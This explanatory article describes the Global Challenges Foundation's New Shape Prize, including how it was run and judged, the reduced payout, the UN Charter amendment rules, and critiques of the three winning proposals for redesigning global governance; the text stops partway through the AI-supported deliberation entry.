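# The New Shape Prize and philanthropic attempts to redesign global governance

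## The foundation, the risks it named and the institutions it wanted to change

The New Shape Prize was a competition in which the Global Challenges Foundation, a private body in Stockholm, invited anyone in the world to propose a better way for states to make joint decisions about the gravest dangers they share. The foundation opened it in November 2016 and offered 5 million US dollars. It received 2,702 entries from 122 countries, and in May 2018 it paid 600,000 dollars to each of three winners, 1.8 million in all. Donors seldom spend money on the design of world institutions, so the competition is one of the few chances to learn what such spending achieves. That question still matters because a coalition of civil society organisations is campaigning for a conference to revise the United Nations Charter, and people who want international bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide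 how to find and pay for good designs.

### The founder and his argument

The Global Challenges Foundation's money came from László Szombatfalvy (1927–2022), who gave 500 million Swedish kronor to set it up in 2012. Born in Budapest, he began to study law after the Second World War but soon switched to art, which was then the least politically sensitive branch of education, according to the foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*. He became a professional illusionist and fled to Sweden in 1956, the year of the Hungarian uprising. He then went to business school and grew rich on the stock market, where he was known for a systematic method of handling risk.

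Szombatfalvy was already interested in world order when Brezhnev and Reagan were in power. In the foreword to Szombatfalvy's book, Anders Wijkman, a former member of the European Parliament and former Assistant Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), recalls a telephone call from that time. Szombatfalvy wanted to finance a feature film against nuclear weapons and in favour of a new world order, and he hoped that Wijkman, then at the Red Cross, could persuade a director such as Ingmar Bergman to make it. Wijkman tried without success.

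Szombatfalvy (2009) sets out the reasoning behind the later competition in *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time*. He begins with four "mega-problems": climate change, other environmental damage, political violence and poverty. He argues that each makes the others worse and that no state can solve any of them alone.

Szombatfalvy then asks how large the risks are, and his background as an investor shows. For ordinary losses, risk is the size of the damage multiplied by its probability, which is how an insurer prices a house fire. He holds that this formula fails when nothing can replace what is lost. In such cases, all that matters about the probability is whether it is small enough to ignore, and he looks to everyday behaviour for the limit. About one flight in a million ended in a crash in the years he examined, and neither passengers nor authorities would tolerate one in a thousand. He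 compares this with a survey of climate experts. Those who felt qualified to judge the Greenland ice sheet gave, on average, a 20 percent probability that it would melt wholly or almost wholly, even if warming up to the year 2200 stayed below 2.7 degrees. The comparison is rough because it sets a count of accidents beside an average of opinions, and Szombatfalvy warns against treating such figures as precise. But he concludes that even if the experts had overestimated the probability a hundredfold, it would still be far above what people accept when they board an aircraft.

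Szombatfalvy names three underlying causes of governments' failure to do more: population growth, poor understanding among the public and politicians, and states that are "far too sovereign". The third motivated the prize. Because no authority stands above the states, they deal with common problems through voluntary agreements, in which he repeatedly finds the same faults. Negotiations drag on while the problem grows, each government bargains for its short-term national interest, and nobody can punish a state that breaks its word. His main example is climate policy, where emissions kept rising after the convention signed in Rio de Janeiro and the Kyoto agreement that followed it.

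From this he argues that global problems need global action, which in turn needs global decisions. He says only a supranational body, whose decisions bind states whether or not they agree, can make such decisions, and that no effective body of that kind exists.

The third step is the weak one, and the book contains a counterexample. When researchers found that industrial chlorine was destroying the ozone layer, most countries banned its release, and they did so without any supranational authority. Szombatfalvy attributes this to the danger being imminent and the remedy fairly cheap. That is plausible, but it means voluntary agreement can work under those conditions, so the argument for a new kind of authority rests on problems such as climate change, where the cost is high and falls unevenly.

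He wanted to replace it with a "global legal order". He rejected a world state modelled on the United States, because languages, cultures, economies and political systems differ too much. States would remain, but they would give up part of their sovereignty to an assembly with power over global questions. International courts would settle disputes between them, and a neutral supranational force would replace national armies. He did not ask that all members be democracies, since that condition would have ruled out any talks with China. The rules would have to be "watertight", so that no group of states could turn the system to its own advantage. If nobody could find watertight rules, he proposed weighing the dangers of the best available design against those of carrying on with fully sovereign states, and adopting the design only if it was clearly safer.

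Szombatfalvy listed the obstacles to such an order: nationalism, suspicion between states, emotional resistance to any supreme authority and the weakness of the UN. He thought the hardest obstacle was the lack of a detailed proposal, which he presumed nobody had yet worked out. The competition followed from that diagnosis. It assumes that good designs are what is missing, but if governments are unwilling to accept a design, a prize for designs will not change that. There was some evidence for this second possibility at the foundation's own event in 2018. Arthur Lyon Dahl, a retired UN environment official and one of the winners, reports in *New Shape Forum, Stockholm* (Dahl, 2018) that a panel there noted that even the moderate proposals published by the Commission on Global Governance in 1995 had achieved little.

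The foundation chose a fixed-sum inducement prize. An inducement prize is money promised for a future achievement, rather than an award for past work. In a fixed-sum prize, the donor sets the total beforehand, and it does not grow with the value of the submissions.

### The risks on the list

The competition asked for improvements to global governance, meaning the rules, organisations and procedures that states and others use to handle, without a world government, problems that cross borders. In its launch announcement, the Global Challenges Foundation (2016) said that the present system had grown up after the Second World War and could no longer cope with the risks of this century. Entrants had to design a decision-making structure within which states could agree on remedies for particular dangers, rather than propose the remedies themselves, such as a plan for cheaper solar power or a nuclear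 test ban.

The structure had to cope with these problems:

- climate change
- other large-scale environmental damage
- violent conflict, including nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction
- extreme poverty
- population growth, which the announcement treated as a background condition that entrants should take into account, citing a UN forecast of 11 billion people by 2100

This list is little changed from the 2009 book. By then the foundation had also adopted the terms of catastrophic risk research. Dahl reports that it used "global catastrophic risk" to mean one that could threaten the existence of at least a tenth of the world's population, or about three quarters of a billion people in 2018. Nuclear war clearly meets that test, and runaway warming would too. Extreme poverty fits it less well. It kills very many people every year, but Szombatfalvy himself wrote that it was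 no direct threat to mankind and could do far less future damage than the other three problems. He included it because of the suffering it already causes and because it makes the other dangers worse. Population growth is also on the list as a cause. He thought it drove nearly all the other problems, and he even denied that a woman has a human right to more than two children, a view many readers will reject.

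AI was absent from the list, and the foundation can hardly have overlooked it. In February 2015, almost two years before the launch, the foundation had published *12 Risks with infinite impact* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), by Dennis Pamlin, who managed its work on global risks, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The twelve risks included AI, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, pandemics, asteroid impacts and super-volcanoes. They also included "future bad global governance", so the report counted a badly designed world authority as a catastrophic risk in its own right. A notice in the report attributed its opinions to Pamlin and Armstrong alone. The executive summary gave the foundation's own, narrower concerns as climate change, other environmental damage and political violence, with their links to poverty and population growth, and the competition kept to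 these. The list did not require entrants to address AI, but they could still propose structures general enough to deal with it.

### How the United Nations decides

Szombatfalvy thought the natural way to create a global legal order was to rebuild the UN from its foundations. Anyone attempting this has to deal with the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that set up the organisation, and with how it divides power between two bodies.

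Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. Most questions need a simple majority of the states present and voting, and important ones need two thirds. Except on the budget and other internal matters, the results are recommendations that governments may ignore. Giving each state one vote also means that voting power bears little relation to population. In the appendix to his book, Szombatfalvy counted 11 states with more than 100 million inhabitants each, which together held 61 percent of humanity, and 44 states with fewer than a million each, which together held 0.2 percent. The largest states have 11 votes in the Assembly and the very small ones have more than 40. A body with real power over climate or weapons could hardly work on that basis, which is why he put so much emphasis on the rules for composing his proposed assembly.

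The Security Council can bind all UN members, but only on matters of peace and security. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision needs nine votes, and on any matter of substance a permanent member can veto it by voting against it. An abstention by a permanent member does not block the decision.

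To change these arrangements, states must amend the UN Charter, and Chapter XVIII provides two ways to do so. Under Article 108, the General Assembly adopts an amendment directly. Under Article 109, member states hold a general conference to review the whole Charter, and the conference recommends changes. In both cases, states must then ratify the changes, which means giving formal consent under their own constitutions, often by a vote of parliament.

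| Step | Majority | With 193 members | Can one permanent member block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly adopts an amendment (Article 108) | Two thirds of all members | 129 | No |
| Assembly and Council call a review conference (Article 109) | Two thirds of all members, and any nine members of the Council | 129, and 9 of 15 | No |
| Conference recommends a change (Article 109) | Two thirds of the conference | 129 if every state takes part | No |
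| States ratify the change (both articles) | Two thirds of all members, including all five permanent members | 129, including the five | Yes |

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of all members in the General Assembly, which is 129 of 193 states. An absence or abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. Then 129 states must ratify the amendment, including every permanent member of the Security Council. Sixty-five states can block it by not ratifying, and one permanent member can block it even if the other 192 states ratify. A permanent member has to veto a Council resolution in public, but it can stop an amendment by leaving it unratified indefinitely. A hostile parliament can also do this against the wishes of its own government.

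No proposal to abolish or weaken the veto can succeed without the consent of the five states that hold it. The same difficulty is central to Szombatfalvy's argument. He wanted a supranational body because sovereign states pursue their own interests and cannot be relied on to agree, but only their agreement can create one.

Article 109 was meant as a partial answer. Richard Ponzio of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, explains its origin in Ponzio (2026), *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*. Many governments at the founding conference in San Francisco disliked the veto, and the article was a compromise that offered them the prospect of a review within ten years. Its third paragraph lowered the threshold for calling a review conference at the Assembly's tenth annual session to a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council.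 In 1955, the year of that session, both bodies agreed that a conference should take place "at an appropriate time". A committee on the arrangements reported into the late 1960s, but the Assembly found each time that the time was not yet right, and no review conference has ever met. One could still be called without the permanent members' consent, since the ten elected members could supply the nine votes needed in the Council, but each of the five could block any Charter change it recommended.

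Member states have amended the UN Charter only five times. Each amendment enlarged the Security Council or the Economic and Social Council, the UN's body for development and social questions, or adjusted the number of votes to fit. The United Nations text of the Charter notes one such adjustment in Article 109, which raised the number of Security Council votes needed from seven to nine. The permanent members can evidently accept reform that doesn't affect their own position.

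Governments that cannot get past the permanent members of the UN Security Council can conclude a separate treaty without their permission, but it binds only the states that join. Governments created the International Criminal Court this way, and China, Russia and the United States have never become parties to it.

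## How the competition was run and judged

The rules of the New Shape Prize allowed entrants to revise the UN system or propose a completely new form of governance. Mats Andersson, the foundation's vice chairman, said in WNYC's *Win $1 Million For Your Bright Idea To Fix The World* (2017) that he was "agnostic" about which they chose. Either way, the model had to be acceptable to major states, a condition that was hard to reconcile with many of the other requirements.

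### What entrants had to submit

Roe (2016), in *FYI/Global Challenges Prize 2017 / A New Shape Remodelling Global Cooperation*, copied the entry requirements, task and assessment criteria to a permaculture mailing list that December. Individuals, groups, universities, companies and associations anywhere could enter, as long as each entry had one contact person. They could submit more than one proposal and write in English, Mandarin, Spanish, Russian, Arabic or French, the UN's six official languages. Entries arrived in all six, according to McCormack Speaks' *Professor Maria Ivanova Served as Chair of Jury for a $5 million*, a notice on a University of Massachusetts blog.

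Each entry had three parts:

- an abstract of up to 1,000 words, covering the institutions in the model, their powers and how people would be appointed to them
- a description of the model, of up to 5,500 words
- an argument of up to 2,750 words, showing how the model met each of the assessment criteria

Together these come to 9,250 words, about the length of a journal article. The Global Challenges Foundation told people who had registered, in an e-mail titled *New Shape Prize 2017*, that entrants could also add references and two illustrations.

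The format enforced the instruction to design a decision-making structure. Entrants had to state in their abstract who appoints the decision-makers and where their mandate ends, so someone with only a remedy for a single risk would have had little to write. The rules also favoured Szombatfalvy's own view of the problem. They called for "collectively binding, long-term decisions" that take account of everyone affected, including future generations. Their introduction named dangers beyond the five on the foundation's main list, among them pandemics, drug-resistant bacteria and large movements of refugees. Entrants also had to explain how their model would handle both current and emerging risks.

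### Seven criteria and a condition

The rules set out seven criteria for assessing the entries:

1. **Core values.** Decisions must serve the good of all humankind and respect the equal value of all human beings.
2. **Decision-making capacity.** The model must generally be able to reach decisions without crippling delays.
3. **Effectiveness.** It must include means of ensuring that its decisions are put into practice.
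4. **Resources and financing.** It must have enough people and money, and must raise the money equitably.
5. **General security.** It must guarantee international security and stop disputes from growing into war. Nations and ethnic groups must have protection from outside attack and help in settling internal disputes fairly.
6. **Flexibility.** It must allow changes to its own structure.
7. **Accountability and transparency.** Decision-makers must answer for what they do, and outsiders must be able to see how they reach decisions. There must be a way to annul decisions that exceed the model's mandate and to step in when institutions fail.

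The condition of acceptability appeared in the task description rather than among the other seven conditions. A model had to be capable of implementation "within the foreseeable future". Under the rules, this meant that it had to be acceptable to major states and the wider international community, and have significant public support. The rules did not specify which states were major or how long the foreseeable future lasted. For any entry that amended the UN Charter, however, the five permanent members of the Security Council were certain to be the states that mattered most.

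Acceptability conflicts with speed. A body can settle a contested question quickly if a majority can outvote the rest, but a powerful state will hesitate to join a body in which others can outvote it. The great powers made a veto in the Security Council a condition of their agreement in 1945. Keeping the veto would preserve many of the delays that the second criterion was meant to remove, but an entrant who proposed abolishing it would have to win over the states that hold it.

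Enforcement raises the same difficulty. Abhijit Banerjee, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had no part in the competition, told WNYC that the UN could not compel countries to act. If the United States abandoned the Paris Agreement on climate change, he said, it would face no repercussions from the UN. A model that met the third criterion would have to change this, and its author would need to explain why the United States should accept penalties it now escapes. Financing is difficult too, because an equitable scheme would take the most from the richest states. Banerjee's ideal, which he called "pie in the sky", was a common fund of 10 percent of the world's annual output, when less than 1 percent was available for such purposes.

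Some of the seven criteria also conflict. If a court can annul decisions that exceed the mandate, every government that loses a vote has a reason to bring a case, which takes time. If members can easily revise the structure, a small state has less reason to trust a guarantee of protection, because a later majority could withdraw it. And a body strong enough to guarantee everyone's security is dangerous if its leaders abuse their power, so the fifth criterion makes the seventh more important and harder to meet.

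The foundation knew about these conflicts and stated in the rules that entrants would have to make trade-offs, and that how they handled them would be an important factor in the assessment. But the rules did not weight the criteria, and they did not specify how assessors should settle disagreements, a question that Laetus in Praesens' *Engaging with any Global Challenge* raised before the judging.

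The judging rules gave little weight to whether governments would accept a proposal. Entrants had to argue their case under each of the seven criteria, which left them fewer than 400 words for each, and none of the criteria covered this. The only related provision was that the assessors would also consider good ideas for establishing the model in reality. An entry could therefore do well on every listed criterion without seriously explaining how to persuade the United States, China or Russia to accept it. At least one winning entry suggests that the jury did not apply the acceptability condition strictly. According to Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, the entry called for a revised UN Charter with a directly elected General Assembly and a standing UN army.

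### From twelve months to eighteen

The Global Challenges Foundation launched the competition on 24 November 2016. Its *Re-Shape Global Cooperation to Tackle Risks to Humanity, Foundation Urges* (2016) gave a deadline of 24 May 2017 and promised the awards for that November. By mid-March 2017 the foundation had moved the deadline to 30 September, and its Japanese-language call for entries, *グローバル・チャレンジ賞2017*, gave April 2018 as the new date for the awards.

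| Stage | Original plan | Revised plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration closes | 15 February 2017 | 31 March 2017 | Over 10,500 registrations |
| Entries close | 24 May 2017 | 30 September 2017 | September 2017 |
| Awards | End of November 2017 | April 2018 | 29 May 2018 |

The competition took 18 months. The deadline was extended by four months, and the foundation used some of that time to look for more entrants. On 6 June 2017, two weeks after the original deadline, the University of Oxford's school of government held an information session for prospective entrants, advertised as *Want $5m to save the world?* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2017).

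The assessors had eight months between the deadline and the awards, two more than originally planned. They had to judge 2,702 entries, roughly one for every four registrations. If every entry had been the maximum length, the total would have been about 25 million words.

### The panels and the jury

Under the original rules, one panel of academics would assess every complete entry between May and August 2017 and pass a long list to an international jury. The jury would draw up a shortlist and later choose the winners from it. The foundation replaced this plan with one that had more stages. Dahl, an entrant, reports in *New Shape Forum, Stockholm* that regional selection panels reviewed all the entries, a global panel chose the semi-finalists, and 14 finalists then went before the jury.

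The change moved most of the power of selection away from the jury. By Dahl's account, a review panel put forward the 14 entries the jury chose among, about half a percent of the total, and panels whose members he does not name had eliminated the rest. Explaining why the competition favoured certain kinds of design would therefore require the panels' reasons even more than the jury's.

The number of semi-finalists is also uncertain. Dahl writes of about a hundred, while Democracy Without Borders put the number at around 60. The lower figure has better support. The Global Challenges Foundation's *New Shape Prize Library* lists 64 different titles, 62 as shortlisted entries and two only as winners, and Dahl himself reports that Carin Ism, the foundation's executive director, told the Forum that the library held all the semi-final proposals. But Democracy Without Borders described the published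 set as a curated selection of semi-finalists, so the panel may have picked about a hundred and the foundation may have published about 60 of them.

Maria Ivanova, a Bulgarian professor of global governance at the University of Massachusetts in Boston, chaired the jury. Her university's notice gives it nine members. Dahl's account names eight, including her. The other seven were:

- Reshma Anand, founder of the Earthy Goods Foundation in India
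- Susan Avery, president emeritus of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the United States
- Jacques Marcovitch, professor of environmental management and international affairs at the University of São Paulo
- Julia Marton-Lefèvre, former director general of the International Union for Conservation of Nature
- Wanjira Mathai of the Wangari Maathai Institute in Kenya
- Folke Tersman, professor of practical philosophy at Uppsala University
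- Anote Tong, former president of Kiribati, a Pacific island state

The eight were distinguished and had much experience of environmental questions. Tong had led the government of a very small country. By Dahl's description, none of the eight held office in a major state or came from China or Russia, so they could judge only as outsiders what those governments would accept.

Ivanova had also been an ambassador for the competition before she chaired the jury. In March 2017, before the foundation had named the judges, she told WNYC that it was "imperative to figure out governance structures not based solely on nation states", and that she wanted private citizens, non-governmental organisations and businesses to take part in world institutions. One of the three winning entries proposed bringing businesses and non-governmental organisations into the UN's decision-making bodies. This does not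 show that her view decided the result, since she was one of eight or nine jurors and many people in the field shared her opinion. But entrants who read the interview could have learned what the future chair hoped to see.

### The New Shape Forum

The final round took place in Stockholm in May 2018. On 26 May each finalist presented and defended a proposal before the jury in private. The New Shape Forum, a conference with more than 200 participants, opened the next day with a public session. Michael Møller, who headed the UN office in Geneva, gave the opening address, and the finalists made short presentations and took questions from the jury.

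On the second day the participants split into three working streams, on new models for global decision-making, reform of existing models, and governance beyond traditional political systems. The foundation asked them to consider how a proposal could become operational, legitimate and viable. Johan Rockström, an environmental scientist on the foundation's board, used the same three terms in his talk that day and added "scalable". These tests overlap with the published criteria but put more weight on whether anyone could make a model work. They could have had little effect on the entries, which the finalists had already written for the seven criteria and defended before the jury.

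The third day began with a speech by Margot Wallström, Sweden's foreign minister, and ended with a gala dinner at which Andersson announced the winners:

- Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Lyon Dahl and Maja Groff, for *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*
- Natalie Samarasinghe, for *A truly global partnership – helping the UN to do itself out of a job*
- Soushiant Zanganehpour, for *AI-supported global governance through bottom-up deliberation*

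Each winning entry received 600,000 dollars. Dahl writes that his team's proposal "came in first", although the equal payments do not indicate a ranking.

### Five million announced, 1.8 million paid

The rules, as copied in Fundit's *New Shape Prize*, a French listing of research funding, set a prize fund of 5 million dollars, which the foundation would distribute "in its entirety" among the shortlisted entries. fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants, carried the same clause. The foundation could decide how to divide the money, and it could make smaller awards for partial solutions, such as a new way of composing a particular decision-making body. At least 1 million dollars would go to "the most distinguished entry or entries".

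The foundation paid out 36 percent of the fund and kept 3.2 million dollars. Whether it broke its promise of at least 1 million depends on how the clause is read. WNYC told its audience that the best entry would receive at least that much, but each winner received only 600,000 dollars. Because the clause includes the words "or entries", the foundation could also count the three winners' combined 1.8 million as meeting the minimum. The promise to distribute the whole fund was unambiguous. Under these rules, the foundation could choose how to divide the money but not how much to pay out.

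The foundation kept advertising the full 5 million dollars after it changed the calendar, both in the Japanese call with the new dates and at the Oxford session in June 2017. After the judging, Kyle Evanoff of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, still described a "$5 million contest" in *Rise of the Prize*. Democracy Without Borders noted in its report on the award ceremony that the foundation had originally announced 5 million, but gave no reason for the change. Dahl wrote only that the foundation "decided to award" 1.8 million. In its current account of its history, the foundation gives the number of entries but neither sum.

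No public explanation from the foundation has been found, nor has a later version of the rules that would have permitted the smaller payment. There are three possible explanations, none supported by direct evidence. The foundation may have rewritten the clause on prize money after it extended the deadline. The jury may have thought that too few entries deserved a large award, although the original rules provided smaller awards for that situation and the foundation made none. Or the foundation may have held money back for the next phase of its work, since it announced at the Forum that it would support groups to develop the best ideas. But the original rules had promised support for the winning ideas in addition to the prize fund, so paying for that support out of the fund would still have departed from the rules.

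## What the finalists and winners proposed

The Global Challenges Foundation sorted its published shortlist into eight categories. It listed one proposal, on strategic foresight, twice, so the shortlist has 62 different entries. Two of the winners appear only on the separate list of awarded entries, so the table covers 12 of the 14 finalists.

| Category | Shortlisted entries | Of which finalists |
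|---|---|---|
| New global governance models | 20 | 4 |
| UN reform proposals | 17 | 1 |
| Community models | 7 | 2 |
| Civil society models | 4 | 0 |
| Communication models | 4 | 1 |
| Economy models | 4 | 3 |
| Scientific and technical models | 3 | 1 |
| Trade models | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 12 |

Of the 62 proposals in the table, 20 are wholly new models and 17 are UN reforms, together 60 percent. The two winners missing from the table also reform the UN, bringing the number of UN reforms to 19. Szombatfalvy had thought it natural to rebuild the UN, but most of the shortlisted proposals started elsewhere. The shortlist reflects the selection panels' choices as much as the entrants' ideas, because the panels had already rejected about 98 percent of submissions.

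The category labels are rough. Thomas Höhne-Sparborth, a finalist who worked for a minerals consultancy, wanted to attach social conditions to patents, and the foundation filed his entry under communication, although it is closer to trade regulation. Patel (2018) explains in *International Development PhD graduate seeks to remodel global cooperation* that a company licensing a patent would have to follow the same good industry practices as the patent's owner. A new Global Partnership for Social Patents would take part in licence agreements so that it could hold companies to those practices.

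Judging by their titles, few of the 17 proposed UN reforms dealt with the veto, though one would have restricted it. Others would have financed the UN with special drawing rights (a reserve asset that the International Monetary Fund creates for its members), given the UN an advisory body, or added an agency for advanced technologies and existential risks.

Some of the new models could have started without the agreement of all governments. Andy Goldring, a finalist who ran a British permaculture charity, wanted to organise a "coalition of the willing" that would work alongside conventional institutions, according to the Permaculture Association's *Andy Goldring*. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Building global governance from small components* (2018) summarises another entry, which proposed a network of councils, each responsible for a single problem. Designs like these avoid the UN Charter's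 amendment procedure but lack the Charter's legal force, so a state can ignore decisions it dislikes. The three winners differed mainly in how they dealt with this trade-off.

### A new Charter with a weighted assembly

Augusto Lopez-Claros (Georgetown University and the World Bank), Arthur Lyon Dahl and Maja Groff (an international lawyer in The Hague) proposed the largest change. Their entry, which Countercurrents (2018) reprinted with the other two winning texts, would give the General Assembly power to pass binding laws on security, peace and the global environment. A revised UN Charter would list these powers, and all others would stay with the member states or the existing agencies. The plan builds on a complete revision of the Charter that the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted in the 1950s and 1960s.

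The case for binding laws rests on the poor record of treaties. In *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, Dahl, Groff and Lopez-Claros point out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, negotiated in 1997, took effect only in 2005, and that the United States, then the largest emitter, never joined. They add that no mechanism exists to make countries give up their income from fossil fuels or to share out the losses.

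Seats in the new Assembly would depend on population:

| Population of the state | Number of states | Representatives each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 300 million | 3 | 40 | 120 |
| 160 to 300 million | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 70 to 160 million | 11 | 10 | 110 |
| 40 to 70 million | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| 20 to 40 million | 22 | 4 | 88 |
| 10 to 20 million | 31 | 3 | 93 |
| 1 to 10 million | 66 | 2 | 132 |
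| Under 1 million | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| All members | 193 | | 758 |

China, with about 1.4 billion people at the time, would have 40 of the 758 representatives. Its share of the votes would grow tenfold, from the current 0.5 percent (one vote in 193) to 5.3 percent. Kiribati, with about 115,000 people, would have one representative, and its share would fall from 0.5 to 0.13 percent. Each Chinese representative would stand for 35 million people, so a citizen of Kiribati would still have about 300 times as much representation as a citizen of China.

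The ceiling of 40 also creates inequality among the largest states. The United States, which had about 325 million people, would have as many representatives as China, so an American would have about four times the weight of a Chinese citizen. Lopez-Claros and his colleagues tried adding economic output to the formula but rejected the result because China and the United States would have held a very large share of the seats.

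If every delegation voted as a block, the 34 most populous states would have 405 votes and could outvote the other 159 states. On some sensitive questions, the entry therefore also requires the agreement of two thirds of the representatives of the 19 most populous states, or 220 of 330. China, India and the United States would have 120 of those representatives and could block such a decision together, but none of them could do it alone.

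National parliaments would choose the representatives for the first eight years. Voters would elect half of them for the next eight years and all of them after that. A second chamber of civil society organisations would advise at first and might later share in making laws.

An Executive Council of 24 members would replace the Security Council. The three most populous states would sit on it permanently, eight of the next 16 would serve in four-year rotations, and the Assembly would choose the other 13 from the remaining states. No member would have a veto. An important decision would need 16 votes, including at least five from the Council's eight most populous members and at least nine from the other 16. Any four of those eight could together block a decision, which a single permanent member can do today.

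Under the new Charter, states in a dispute would first have to try negotiation, mediation or another peaceful method. If that failed, the Assembly or the Executive Council could send the case to the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. The Court can now hear a case only if the states involved have consented, and by the entry's count only 71 had accepted its jurisdiction in general. The new Charter would require all 193 UN members to do so. A state that ignored a judgment would face sanctions and, as a last resort, military action.

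The UN would have its own army for this, with 500,000 to 1 million full-time volunteers and a larger reserve. No country could supply more than 3 percent of the personnel, and the army could have no bases in the eight most populous states. All states would have to join the International Criminal Court, and people who had exhausted their national courts could take complaints to a new human rights tribunal. A UN bill of rights would protect people from the strengthened UN.

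States would give the new UN a fixed share of their sales taxes, much as members of the European Union do, so that the money would not depend on annual votes in each parliament. The entry estimates that 0.1 percent of world output would have raised 75.5 billion dollars in 2016. It puts the yearly cost of 800,000 soldiers at about 70 billion, nearly all of that sum. Even this looks low, because it allows only 87,500 dollars per soldier, including equipment, when the United States was spending more than 400,000 dollars for each active member of its forces. The new UN would probably need several times 0.1 percent of world output to equip an army with the "latest weapons", as the entry proposes.

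The proposal falls far short of the test that major states find it acceptable. All five permanent members would lose the veto, and three of them would also lose their permanent seats. Russia would share eight seats in rotation with 15 other states. France and the United Kingdom have too few people even for that group, so they would compete with 172 other countries for 13 seats. China and the United States would keep permanent seats, but both would have to accept the International Criminal Court, which neither has joined. China would also eventually have to let its citizens elect its representatives, a condition Szombatfalvy had deliberately avoided. All five would have to give up their nuclear weapons, under a plan with two years of preparation and ten years of reductions.

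Lopez-Claros and his colleagues replied that a crisis can quickly change what governments will accept. Nobody in 1938 would have believed in a European Union, they wrote, yet six countries founded its forerunner in 1951. The example is fair, but it took a world war to change governments' minds, and the competition had asked for proposals that states would accept within the foreseeable future.

They also planned for what to do if the permanent members blocked the new Charter. The Assembly would first try to remove those members' power over amendments, but that change is itself an amendment, and under Article 108 it needs ratification by the same five states. The entry's alternative is for a large majority of governments to change the rule in practice by acting as if it no longer applied. If that failed too, willing states would found a new organisation without the others, as they had done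 with the International Criminal Court. Although a court can do useful work with partial membership, a disarmament system can't, because few governments would reduce their armies to what they needed for internal order while China, Russia and the United States stayed outside and kept theirs.

### A UN that hands over most of its work

Natalie Samarasinghe, who ran the United Nations Association in Britain, designed her entry to avoid the Security Council's permanent members. In *A Truly Global Partnership*, Samarasinghe (2018) called reform of the Council a "red herring" and wrote that "it is not for lack of ideas that progress remains elusive." She blamed a lack of political will and the privileges that powerful states protect. Her explanation contradicts Szombatfalvy's premise for the competition, that the main obstacle was the lack of a detailed design.

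Her plan was to make the UN smaller and better at fewer things. She reckoned that development work took about three quarters of its funding and two thirds of its staff, although local organisations and companies could often do the work better and more cheaply. The UN would give up most of this work. It would keep the tasks that others can't easily take on:

- mediation and other political work in conflicts
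- peacekeeping and security
- the protection of human rights
- humanitarian aid in complex emergencies
- international laws and technical standards, such as those for aviation safety

Each agency would decide which of its tasks to transfer and would advertise them on a common website. Companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) would compete for the contracts. The winning bidder and the agency would plan the handover together and consult the people who depended on the service. The UN would support the new provider with money or staff for as long as necessary, and experts and the public would assess the results.

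The second part of the plan would change who runs the agencies. Samarasinghe modelled it on the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers have voted alongside governments since 1919. She wanted states to fill half the places on each governing body, and businesses, NGOs and youth organisations to share the other half. The World Food Programme's board, for example, would grow from 36 member states to 72 members, with 12 from each of the three new groups. The general conference of an agency with 193 member states would gain 192 members, so the states would keep a majority of one if they all voted together.

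States would also choose which organisations could join a general conference. Each organisation would need two thirds of their votes and would serve a five-year term, renewable once. That makes the plan easier for governments to accept, but 65 of 193 states could keep out any organisation that criticised them, and an NGO that wanted a second term would have good reason to be careful about criticising states.

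Companies would help govern agencies that award contracts to companies, which could create a conflict of interest. Samarasinghe recognised that the system might favour particular groups. As safeguards, she proposed that independent experts vet candidates and investigate complaints, and that the agencies draw on the expertise of members who were not bidding for a contract. She modelled the experts on the UN's human rights investigators, who she said received little support and no pay.

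Two of Samarasinghe's revenue estimates are about 100 times too high. She calculated that ten companies with revenues of 5 billion dollars each would provide 500 million dollars a year if they paid dues of 0.01 percent, but they would provide only 5 million. She also proposed a fee for members of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for responsible business. She wrote that charging some of the world's largest companies 0.01 percent of their market value would raise 64.5 billion dollars, more than the whole UN system cost in a year. On her own figures, it would raise about 650 million.

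She offered the larger figure as an illustration and did not expect to collect that much, but she relied on it to argue that there was "no shortage of money". To raise 64.5 billion, the companies would have to pay 1 percent of their market value every year, and many would leave because membership is voluntary. She won despite the error, although resources and financing was one of the judging criteria.

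Of the three winning plans, hers still comes closest to meeting the acceptability condition. It needs no amendment of the UN Charter, and the agencies' members could adopt it one agency at a time. Some agencies would need more than a simple vote. At the World Health Organization, for example, two thirds of the member states must formally accept any change to its constitution, but no single state can block one. The large donors would welcome money from other sources. Poorer countries, where most of the development work takes place, would be harder to persuade that a contractor would serve them as well as the UN does.

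This realism means that the plan does little about the largest risks. The competition had asked for a way to make binding decisions, but Samarasinghe left the Security Council as it was, hoping that better crisis prevention would gradually make it less important. That might work for civil wars that grow out of poverty or bad government, but it would hardly affect a nuclear confrontation between two permanent members, and it would not require any government to cut its emissions.

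### A citizen's proposal on an AI-supported platform

Soushiant Zanganehpour, founder of the software company Swae, based his proposal on citizens instead of states. He argued that politicians who make sacrifices for the common good risk their careers, and that ordinary people would be more willing to make concessions if they could decide for themselves. His entry combined online tools with new city, national and global institutions.

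Suppose that a woman in São Paulo wants a system for tracking carbon emissions that does not penalise economic growth, which is one of the entry's own examples. The entry describes its tools and institutions one by one, but they suggest the following route:

1. She registers a digital identity on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and that none of them can alter alone. This is meant to stop people from taking part under several names.
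2. She writes her proposal without revealing her name to other users. AI software finds relevant facts, improves the language and suggests a clearer structure.
3. Other users discuss the proposal. A second program analyses the discussion and looks for points on which opposing groups agree.
4. Users try out the proposal in a digital model of São Paulo that contains current data, and a budget simulator compares it with rival ideas.
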